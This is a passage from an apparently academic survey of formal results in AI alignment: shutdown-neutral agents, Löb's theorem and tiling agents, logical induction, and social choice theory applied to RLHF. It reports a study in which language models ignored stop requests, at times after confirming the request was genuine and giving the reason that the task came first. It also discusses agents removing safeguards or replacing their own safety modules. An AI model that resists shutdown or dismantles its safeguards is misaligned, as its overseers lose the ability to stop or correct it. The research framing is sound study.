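His other objection is that POST makes agents worse at their work. In one of his examples, an agent has two steps to collect coins but can press a button to get three more steps, enough to collect every coin. An ordinary agent presses it, but a neutral one presses it only half the time, however many coins it would gain. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday one, since an agent that always chose the longer run would violate POST.

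In practice the loss would take another form. A Neutrality+ agent that is uncertain how long it will operate doesn't choose at random and can make long-term investments, but it won't give up anything to stay in operation longer, even when its user would want it to. Whether that is worth accepting depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown, which Thorstad thinks remains an open question.

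### Do the conditions describe language models?

The theorems apply to agents with stable preferences about shutdown. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) collected evidence on whether current language models have such preferences. They inserted requests to stop into recorded software work and gave seven models a way to check whether each request came from the operator. In 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one coding benchmark, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with developers.

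An agent that met the First Theorem's conditions and preferred to carry on would reliably resist shutdown. The models' behaviour varied much more with the setting and the wording. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9 per cent of trials on the first benchmark and 11.7 per cent on the second. In the developer sessions, it disregarded 18.2 per cent of plain requests to stop. When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking requests, Qwen's failure rate on the second benchmark rose to 47.5 per cent, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23 per cent. So part of the apparent resistance may come from doubt about who sent the request. In 77 per cent of the failures without a check, the model continued the task without refusing the request.

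Some of the results are closer to what the theorems assume. In the developer sessions, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in these sessions, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. That looks like a preference for continuing, though the stated reason may not be the real one. These trials also measured how models responded after a request arrived, so they provide no evidence about how much a model would give up beforehand to prevent one.

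## Löb's theorem and an agent's trust in its own reasoning

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with a shutdown button to build other agents only if those agents would also obey shutdown commands. To meet this requirement, an agent needs a way to know how the agents it builds will behave. Mathematical proof would give it the most certainty, but Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, limits what a proof system can prove about its own reliability. This is an obstacle for any agent that tries to prove its successor trustworthy.

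### Proof systems and soundness

A proof system consists of axioms, which are its starting sentences, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms are about the whole numbers. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent system can still prove false sentences.

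Whether a system is sound depends on what its sentences are about. In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Rogers gives the example of a chess-playing agent that doesn't know about castling. The agent may follow its rules of reasoning perfectly and still reach false conclusions about a real game.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that arithmetic can describe proofs. If every sentence and proof has a code number, "P has a proof" becomes a claim that a number with a certain property exists. Peano arithmetic can therefore express its own soundness, one sentence at a time, as "if P is provable in Peano arithmetic, then P", which logicians write as □P → P. Most people who use Peano arithmetic believe every sentence of this form.

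### Löb's theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem states that if a system proves □P → P, then it already proves P. It applies to every system T at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, and its proof uses three facts about provability in such systems:

- If T proves A, then T also proves □A, because it can check a proof that someone has written out.
- T proves that if "A → B" and A are both provable, then B is provable.
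- T proves that if A is provable, then □A is provable.

The proof also needs a sentence L that refers to itself. Gödel's method gives an L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Now suppose that T proves □P → P.

1. If L has a proof, then "□L → P" has one too, because the two are equivalent. By the third fact, □L also has a proof. Together these give a proof of P. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □L → □P.
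2. T proves □P → P by assumption, so it also proves □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. By the first fact, T proves □L.
5. From □L and □L → P, T proves P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is the sentence "0 = 1". T can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so proving "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that 0 = 1 has no proof, or in other words that T is consistent. If T could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system of this strength therefore can't prove its own consistency.

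Löb's theorem is not a reason to doubt Peano arithmetic. Once T has proved P, it can trivially prove □P → P. But it can't establish that proofs not yet found will have true conclusions.

An agent that gives up the assumption that Peano arithmetic is sound loses some of its ability to solve problems, even in ordinary mathematics. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic can prove this for each particular height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. A system that adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is sound can prove the general statement.

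### Why an agent can't approve its equal

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, applied Löb's theorem to AI systems that modify themselves or build successors. Their draft, announced that June in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, introduced tiling agents. These agents approve building successors that reason and choose much as they do, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

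Suppose an agent runs a dam to protect a downstream town from flooding. It moves a gate only after proving in its system T that the move is safe. Handing the gates over to a faster successor that follows the same rule, also using T, is itself an action, so the agent must first prove that every move the successor makes will be safe.

The agent can easily prove that the successor acts only on proofs. But to conclude that the successor's moves will be safe, it must also prove, for every possible move, that the move is safe if T proves it is. One possible move is to open all the gates at once, which the agent can prove would flood the town. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if opening all the gates is provably safe, then it is safe", T also proves that opening all the gates is safe. This contradicts the proof that it would flood the town, so T would be inconsistent. Since everything follows from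 a contradiction, the agent would approve any action.

If T is consistent, an agent that uses T can only approve a successor that uses a weaker system. An agent that uses T plus the assumption that T is sound can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can only approve one that uses less than T, and so on. With three such assumptions, an agent can have three generations of successors before later ones have to start giving up parts of T itself. Even infinitely many assumptions don't help, because any descending series of such systems ends after finitely many steps.

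The obstacle depends on these conditions:

- The agent takes an action only if it has a proof that the action is good.
- It has to prove within its own system that whatever the successor proves is true.
- The successor uses the same system.
- The agent doesn't know in advance what the successor will do.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the last condition the Vingean principle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain that the agent must base its trust on general properties of the successor, without predicting particular actions. If the dam agent could predict that its successor would open gate 3 at noon, it could check that action itself, and Löb's theorem wouldn't be an obstacle. But the agent would have little reason to build a successor whose every action it could predict.

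### The constructions of 2013

Loosening the definition of an acceptable action does not solve the problem. Suppose an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. Then T can prove from the definition that if an action is provably acceptable, it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action is acceptable, including flooding the town.

Another idea is an endless chain of systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each system assumes that the next is sound and none assumes its own soundness. All of them are equally strong, so trust wouldn't shrink from one generation to the next. But adding 1 to every index turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ can prove this and assumes T₁ is sound, so it can prove its own soundness and is inconsistent.

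Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a consistent version of the chain that blocks that last argument. In their version, Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. For any particular n, Peano arithmetic can check this by calculation, so each system does trust the next. But the systems can't prove that the condition holds for every n, so T₀ can't prove that its own proofs carry over to T₁.

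The drawback is that an agent using T₀ falsely believes that ordinary set theory is inconsistent. T₀ proves that if no number encoded a contradiction in set theory, T₀ could trust itself and would therefore be inconsistent. From this, T₀ proves that some number does encode such a contradiction.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction adds a symbol k for a whole number that the axioms don't specify. If k is greater than zero and the system proves a statement about k, the agent may conclude the same statement for k − 1. For example, if the successor has a proof that opening a gate will be safe for k steps, its parent can conclude that opening it will be safe for k − 1 steps. The system is consistent whatever the value of k, so people outside it can read k as a billion, or any larger number, and expect the chain of trust to last that long. The agents inside the system can't prove this.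 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented both constructions as technical results, and it isn't clear what k would mean to a real agent.

The obstacle is easier to avoid if the agent has one rule for changes to itself and another for actions in the outside world. It could then approve a change to itself just by checking that the new version follows the same two rules. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff didn't want to rely on this distinction, because an agent is part of the world it acts on. If its rules forbade a change to its own code, it might build an outside device that made the same change.

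### Replacing truth with probability

A more ambitious approach drops the requirement that the agent prove its own soundness with certainty. It started from Alfred Tarski's theorem from the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own definition of truth. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a language can still contain its own probability function, which assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about the probabilities it assigns.

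Their system satisfies two principles. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the claim that it does. If the system assigns a probability above zero to the claim that a sentence's probability lies from a to b inclusive, then the sentence's probability is in that range.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced the result, illustrates it with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Giving it less than 30 per cent makes it true, and giving it 30 per cent or more makes it false, so nobody with exact knowledge of their own probabilities can settle on a consistent answer. The new system assigns the sentence a probability of 30 per cent but lacks exact knowledge of that figure. It assigns about a 30 per cent chance to the figure being slightly below 0.3 and about a 70 per cent chance to its being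 slightly above, while remaining certain that it lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001.

The system therefore can't know its own probabilities exactly, but it can know them to any desired precision. Christiano and colleagues thought this a small loss, since people have to treat most meaningful claims as probable anyway. Their proof also relies on a fixed-point theorem, which shows that suitable probabilities exist but doesn't provide a way to compute them. For this reason, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* doesn't present the obstacle as solved. Solving it would require a computable version and a demonstration that a self-modifying agent could use it.

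Consistent beliefs of this kind are also not enough for good decisions, as a reader of the announcement showed. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 0.1". An agent can take $5 or a gamble that pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. It gives G a probability of 0.1, so the gamble should be worth $9. But if the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the two principles don't restrict what it believes would happen if it gambled. It might think G would probably be true in that case, which would make the gamble worth less than $5. It would then take the $5, even though its beliefs satisfy both principles.

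New information can also overturn a conclusion based on probabilities, though it never invalidates a proof. Suppose an agent accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average, and is offered one that pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails. The bet is worth $30, so the agent accepts. If it learns that the coin has landed tails, the bet is worth only $10 and it should refuse. An untrusted part of the agent could therefore do harm just by withholding information. To guarantee trust in a successor that reasoned with probabilities, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had to require it to observe every uncertain quantity before it acted.

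### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method for computing the probabilities of mathematical sentences. A common argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who violates them a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. Demski and colleagues point out that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the bettor. That assumption is hard to interpret in mathematics, because two people with the same information may have spent different amounts of time working out what follows from it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required only that the probabilities be hard to exploit.

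The logical induction algorithm works like a market in which computer programs trade bets on mathematical sentences, and the prices serve as probabilities. It sets prices so that no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor, a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, comes to trust its own later beliefs. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim that some distant digit of pi is a 7. If it then assumes that more calculation will lead it to give the claim a probability above 0.9, its present probability under that assumption is also at least about 0.9. It can defer in this way to calculations it hasn't yet done. A proof system can't do the equivalent, because it would have to prove that any proof it finds later will have a true conclusion.

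This trust is approximate and holds only in the long run. The theorem doesn't specify how long the system must run before its trust becomes reliable, and the system's early beliefs can be almost anything. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The theorem concerns only belief, so it doesn't show that an agent would keep its own decision procedure unchanged.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

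Demski and colleagues study that question by dropping the condition that the agent acts only on proof. Stuart Armstrong had noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that agents that reason probabilistically tile. In *Understanding Trust*, an agent trusts another agent, or a later version of itself, if it would not prefer to modify that agent when given the chance.

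They use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. An agent willing to pay gains $45 on average. Most agents would refuse once they saw heads, because paying would then be a loss. Before the toss, they would therefore want to modify themselves into agents that pay. An updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays the $10 and has no need to modify itself.

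In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, and there is a short proof that it tiles. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the world is fair, meaning that rewards depend only on behaviour, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But as Demski and colleagues admit, we learn little about trust from this. The agent settles everything in a single calculation, so it never has to rely on a later decision that it can't predict.

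In an earlier version, the agent chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose the agent chooses twice between a red button and a green one, and doesn't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice has less than a one in three chance of being green, it does better to press red. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself to coordinate its choices, so a theorem about it has to exclude situations like this.

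Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They further assume that each self-modification changes only one decision and can't lead to further modifications, and that forcing a decision by self-modification is worth the same as making that decision. They also assume that the agent knows it always picks the action with the highest expected utility, though it need not know which action that will be, and that it expects its choices in different situations to fit together.

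The most demanding assumption is "Faith in Joint Argmax", under which the agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option it could pick for itself now. The theorem then follows quickly. Self-modification can at most give the agent the best combination of a present action and a later one. The agent already expects that much without modifying itself, so it has nothing to gain. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they concede that it comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

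The theorem also does not rule out self-modification when the agent is indifferent to the change. For example, the agent could remove a safeguard if doing so brought it neither gain nor loss.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the most demanding assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choices by at most $1, for example, self-modification can look at most $1 better than leaving itself alone. The agent then learns from experience, so its average error shrinks towards zero. The argument still needs either an extra condition on how the agent's choices in different situations are related or a requirement that the agent explore its environment. Because the guarantee covers only the average error, it doesn't rule out occasional large errors.

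### Cooperation between programs

Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

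Now suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against a program that differed from it by a single space. In 2014 Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

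Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots will cooperate with each other. This is surprising because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both might search for ever or give up and defect. Let P be the sentence "both programs cooperate". If P is provable (□P), each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. The proof system can prove this implication, □P → P, from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem it then proves P, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

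The theorem helps here because the programs make P true by acting on a proof of it. The dam agent, by contrast, needed □P → P even for false sentences such as "opening all the gates is safe", which no proof could make true.

FairBot searches through infinitely many possible proofs, which no real program can do. In 2016, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. His version replaces "P is provable" with "P has a proof of at most a certain length". The conclusion still holds for all sufficiently large limits, as long as the permitted length grows fast enough. Two FairBots that give up after a finite search therefore cooperate if their limits are high enough. Neither needs more computing time than the other to predict it, because a short general argument covers both and neither has to simulate the other. The result still requires programs that can read each other's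 code and act on proofs.

### Is the definition of trust at fault?

Rogers accepts Löb's theorem and the 2013 proofs but denies that they create a problem for AI. The same argument would show that an agent can't trust itself, and Rogers thinks a definition of trust with that result must be wrong. To act on its reasoning at all, an agent has to believe that the reasoning applies to the world, but it can't prove this from nothing, just as nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past. Rogers places this belief outside the proof system because it concerns how the system's sentences relate to the world. An agent willing to act on its own proofs should be equally willing to act on a successor's proofs in the same system.

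A critic who debated the post with Rogers asked what such an agent would do differently. If the belief affects how the agent reasons, the agent is using a stronger system, the original plus the assumption that the original is sound. It can trust a successor that uses the original system but not one that uses the stronger system, so trust still shrinks from each agent to its successor. If the belief doesn't affect its reasoning, the agent is the same as the one in the 2013 paper and faces the same obstacle.

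Rogers answered that both agents may hold the extra belief as long as they accept only proofs in the original system. The critic objected that the first agent would then have to prove in the original system that building the successor was safe, which Löb's theorem prevents. In the critic's view, trusting an agent means being willing to rely on it for important tasks. If an agent can't rely on its own later decisions, the fault lies in its design.

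The critic later wrote that insisting on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle had been a mistake, though the critic still did not understand what agent Rogers had in mind. Rogers's point does show that a designer can give an agent the rule "act on any valid proof in this system" without requiring a proof that the system is sound. The agent could then use a proof that someone else supplies. But building a successor is also an action, and if the agent must prove that action safe, it faces the obstacle again. The designer would need a separate rule for approving successors, similar to the separate rules for internal changes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered.

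Rogers also proposes that an agent treat the soundness of its reasoning as an uncertain belief to test. The agent would revise its system, or its interpretation of the system, when its conclusions turned out to be false. Like the probabilistic approaches, this gives up certainty, and it works only where the agent can survive its mistakes.

### Do self-modifying agents need proofs?

Soon after the 2013 paper, a graduate student with experience in program verification raised a more practical objection in a debate with a defender of the research. The student argued that an AI that modifies itself can choose modifications that are easy to check. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and work out which groups could lead to which others, so that it had to check only a finite diagram. Methods like this have succeeded with fairly complex software,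 and people don't seem to run into Löb's theorem when they reason about their own plans. The student wanted to see a concrete case in which the obstacle prevented something useful.

The defender replied that the research concerned a difficulty with long chains of successors, not Rice's theorem or other limits on analysing arbitrary programs. The first AI can't check the design of the millionth, because a far more capable AI will have designed it. It can only argue that each AI in the chain builds safe successors because it reasons correctly, but Löb's theorem blocks this step. The defender couldn't give a concrete case because nobody knew how to build such an AI.

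They also disagreed about how much certainty a self-modifying AI needs. If it makes a million changes and each has a one in a million chance of going disastrously wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. The defender doubted that ordinary human reasoning could make each change safe enough and knew of no alternative to formal proof. The student thought that some other kind of reasoning would probably be reliable and avoid the obstacle.

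Another participant described an AI that bakes cakes in a box containing a button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan that might press the button. If the AI proposes to replace a slow sorting algorithm in its code with a faster one, there is no obvious reason for the module to veto the change. Many improvements are like this because they leave the safety module alone. The obstacle matters when the AI proposes to replace the safety module itself with one that is equally powerful or better. How serious the obstacle is therefore depends partly on whether an AI can become very capable without changing its safety module.

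Today's language models don't choose actions by searching for formal proofs, so they don't meet the obstacle's first condition. The broader question of whether an AI would preserve its own safeguards still applies to them.

### The research after 2013

The *tiling agents* page of the online forum LessWrong lists further attempts over the next decade. They include a 2014 extension of the construction with the unknown number k and a 2015 draft based on logics that tolerate contradictions. Two posts from 2018 describe attempts to combine tiling with probability, and one is titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". Abram Demski left MIRI in 2024, sought funding and collaborators to continue the work, and published *Understanding Trust* with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport in 2025.

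Demski and colleagues describe their theorems as mathematical sketches that are still far from practical advice. They see the main gap as computational uncertainty, which an agent has when it hasn't had time to work out what follows from its information. Logical induction handles this for beliefs, but it fits poorly with updateless decision theory, because an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are nearly arbitrary.

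Demski and colleagues want an agent that uses later calculations unless it has a good reason to ignore them. They illustrate this with a variant of the coin game in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice tosses before the one that counts. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay the $10 only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. They would like an agent to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, but they don't yet know how to define an "observation" when the agent learns something just by thinking.

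The natural answer is to treat the agent's complete set of beliefs at a given moment as the observation, but then the agent has no probability for the observation that its decision depends on. At any time, a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities would be much longer than any of them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified form of logical induction that also assigns probabilities to such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few further conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem, but they haven't proved it.

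## Arrow's theorem and learning from many people's feedback

The agents discussed so far serve one person or pursue one goal. AI companies, however, train language models on the judgements of many people, who often disagree. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. This process combines the annotators' preferences into a single reward function, even when they disagree. Social choice theory studies how to combine preferences, and its best-known result is an impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

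### Arrow's theorem

Arrow studied social welfare functions, which are rules that turn many people's rankings of the options into one ranking. He proved that no such rule for three or more options satisfies all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Completeness and transitivity: the result is a proper ranking, with no gaps or circles.
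- Unanimity, also known as Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers A to B, the result ranks A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B in the result depends only on how each person orders A and B.
- No dictator: there is no single person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.

Majority voting on each pair of options can violate transitivity. Suppose Jo ranks three options A > B > C, Kim ranks them B > C > A, and Lee ranks them C > A > B. Jo and Lee prefer A to B, Jo and Kim prefer B to C, and Kim and Lee prefer C to A. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so none can come first.

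One proof of the theorem uses the same three rankings. A group is decisive if the result ranks one option above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else thinks. By unanimity, all the voters together are decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group. For example, suppose Jo and Kim are decisive together.

1. Both prefer B to C, so the result ranks B above C.
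2. If the result also ranks A above C, Jo has prevailed alone, because Kim and Lee both prefer C to A.
3. If it doesn't, then C is at least as high as A, so by transitivity B is above A. In that case Kim has prevailed alone, because Jo and Lee both prefer A to B.
4. By independence, the person who prevailed will do so on that pair whatever anyone thinks of the third option.

This power then extends to other pairs. Suppose Jo can always get A ranked above C, and that Jo ranks the options A, C, B while everyone else puts C above both A and B. The result ranks A above C because of Jo and C above B by unanimity, so it ranks A above B, however the others order A and B. Repeating this argument gives Jo the same power over every pair. In a larger population, the decisive group keeps shrinking until one person is left.

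Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, based on the later literature, that a rule for combining rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators and small ruling groups. Many rules do this, and they can give different results. In their example, four voters rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A.

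- The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- Ranked pairs starts from the majority verdicts, which form a circle here: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. It drops the narrowest one, which leaves B first, C second and A third.

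The Borda count violates independence. If every voter moved A to the bottom without changing the order of B and C, B would lead C by 36 points to 33.

### Strength of preference and Harsanyi's theorem

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, which don't show how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. Suppose Jo, Kim and Lee could also rate, on a common scale, how much they value each option.

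| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Kim | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Lee | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Ranking the options by their total worth to everyone removes the cycle. There is no dictator, an option that everyone prefers to another ranks above it, and the order of A and B depends only on what A and B are worth to each person.

This works only if the numbers are comparable between people, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are not. If all of Lee's numbers were multiplied by ten, they would describe the same preferences, but C would win with a total of 10.2. In 1977 Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved a version of Arrow's theorem for utilities without a common scale, under an added continuity condition, so measuring how strongly each person feels is not enough without a way to compare those feelings between people.

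In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a more positive theorem about a fixed group of people. It assumes that each person's preferences between lotteries, and the group's, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, and prefers one whenever they all do. Under these assumptions, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with no negative weights. Because the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility can depend only on theirs. That dependence must be a weighted sum because expected utility is an average over outcomes for the group and for each member.

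Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's because it concerns one set of preferences at a time and doesn't require Arrow's independence condition, which applies when those preferences change. It also leaves the weights open, so someone still has to decide how much each person's utility counts. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group might reasonably violate the independence axiom for lotteries. If two patients need a treatment equally and there is only one dose, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, but a sum of utilities ranks the coin toss no higher.

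### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that unanimity can also conflict with a very weak form of individual liberty, which requires only that at least two people each decide one private matter. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook, retells Sen's example of two men, Prude and Lewd, and a scandalous book. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

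If Prude chooses between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, nobody reads it. If Lewd chooses between reading it himself and nobody reading it, Lewd reads it. But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd read it. So nobody reading it beats Prude reading it, which beats Lewd reading it, which beats nobody reading it.

The proof doesn't use independence of irrelevant alternatives, so weakening that condition doesn't help. The conflict arises because each man has preferences about what the other reads. A designer could avoid the conflict by ignoring such preferences, but some of them seem worth respecting, such as not wanting other people to see instructions for building a bomb.

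### Mishra's argument

Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies both theorems to RLHF. Arrow's theorem implies that no rule for combining annotators' preferences can meet all the conditions without giving one annotator all the power. Two companies with different rules could therefore end up with different models, even if their annotators had the same preferences. Sen's theorem implies that a democratically trained model cannot respect the private preferences of more than one person. Mishra concludes that RLHF cannot align a model with everyone. He recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build models for narrower groups of users.

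The argument from Arrow's theorem shows that developers have to choose a rule for combining feedback and that the choice matters. They can still treat annotators equally, since the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs all give every vote the same weight.

The argument from Sen's theorem is weaker. In Mishra's example, a model can say that a political party is fascist, that it isn't, or that the matter is complicated. One annotator ranks these answers "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra lets the second annotator decide both of the pairs in the example, which produces that annotator's own ranking and no contradiction. The paradox appears only if the first annotator decides between "fascist" and "not fascist" while the second decides between "not fascist" and "complicated". But what a model tells all its users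 is hardly a private matter for either annotator. Sen's theorem also shows only that some combinations of preferences conflict, so it doesn't establish Mishra's claim that every model trained by RLHF is misaligned with every user in some way.

### How RLHF differs from voting

In standard voting theory, each voter ranks every candidate on a fixed list. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that the options in RLHF are all possible answers to all possible prompts, and each annotator compares only a few of them. The annotators may not be representative of the users, and the reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared. Dai and Fleisig therefore restate conditions such as unanimity to cover unseen answers and people who gave no feedback.

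| Arrow's assumption | Does it hold when a reward model learns from comparisons? |
|---|---|
| Everyone ranks all the options | No, each annotator compares a few pairs |
| Unrestricted domain | Yes, training can use any combination of preferences |
| Completeness and transitivity | Yes, because rewards are numbers and so always form a ranking |
| No dictator | Yes, provided that no one annotator's comparisons outweigh all the others |
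| Unanimity | Only in special cases, such as when the model can give every answer any reward |
| Independence | No, comparisons with other answers affect the order of any two |

RLHF avoids Arrow's conclusion mainly by violating independence of irrelevant alternatives. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain how in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann rationality applied to two options, with one reward function for everybody. If the model can give each answer any reward, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate at the best fit. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, the rewards rank the answers by how often they win, which is the same order the Borda count gives.

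For example, suppose five annotators rank three answers B, A, C, three rank them A, C, B, and two rank them C, B, A. Across all pairwise comparisons, B wins 12 times and A wins 11 times, so B gets the higher reward. If the developers then add a paraphrase of C that everyone considers as good as C, A wins 19 times and B wins 17 times, so A gets the higher reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

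Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this sensitivity to near-copies could matter in practice. In 2025 Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proved that a weighted form of training removes it. Each answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it, so near-copies split one weight between them. The proof assumes that preferences change smoothly between similar answers, and the weights depend on how the designer measures similarity.

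Violating independence is not always a fault. *Aggregation* explains that the Borda count satisfies a weaker condition, which lets the result also depend on how many options each person places between A and B. That number is a rough sign of how strongly the person prefers one to the other. The Borda count therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which critics say makes the results bland.

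### When a reward model reverses a unanimous preference

A real reward model can't set the reward for each answer independently, because the same parameters determine all the rewards. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this constraint can make the model violate even unanimity. In the paper's setting, a list of numerical features describes each answer, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Each annotator's preferences also follow a weighted sum of the features, with weights that differ between annotators. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a reward model while the rest stays fixed.

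Ge and colleagues consider Pareto optimality, which is Arrow's unanimity condition, and pairwise majority consistency. Pairwise majority consistency applies when some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers. It requires the reward model to produce that ranking if some choice of weights does.

Training chooses the weights that minimise a loss, a penalty summed over all the comparisons. Ge and colleagues prove that both conditions can fail for any loss function that is lower somewhere than at zero and is either strictly convex or both convex and non-decreasing. This includes the Bradley–Terry loss. The failure can occur even if every annotator has compared every pair.

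A simplified version of their example has three answers with two features each.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Two annotators value detail and clarity equally, so they rank the answers A, B, C. A third cares only about having less detail and ranks them C, B, A. The annotators split two to one on every pair, so the rewards that minimize the Bradley–Terry loss are evenly spaced. Detail alone produces evenly spaced rewards, so the best weights are about 0.47 for detail and exactly 0 for clarity.

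Now suppose we add a near-copy of C with slightly less detail and a gain in clarity twice as large as that loss. All three annotators prefer it to C. The first two gain more from the added clarity than they lose from the missing detail, and the third likes less detail. But the reward model gives no weight to clarity, so it ranks the near-copy below C. Adding the near-copy shifts the model's weights slightly, so Ge and colleagues also add near-copies of A and B to keep the comparisons balanced. They prove that the shift is too small to matter if the copies are close enough.

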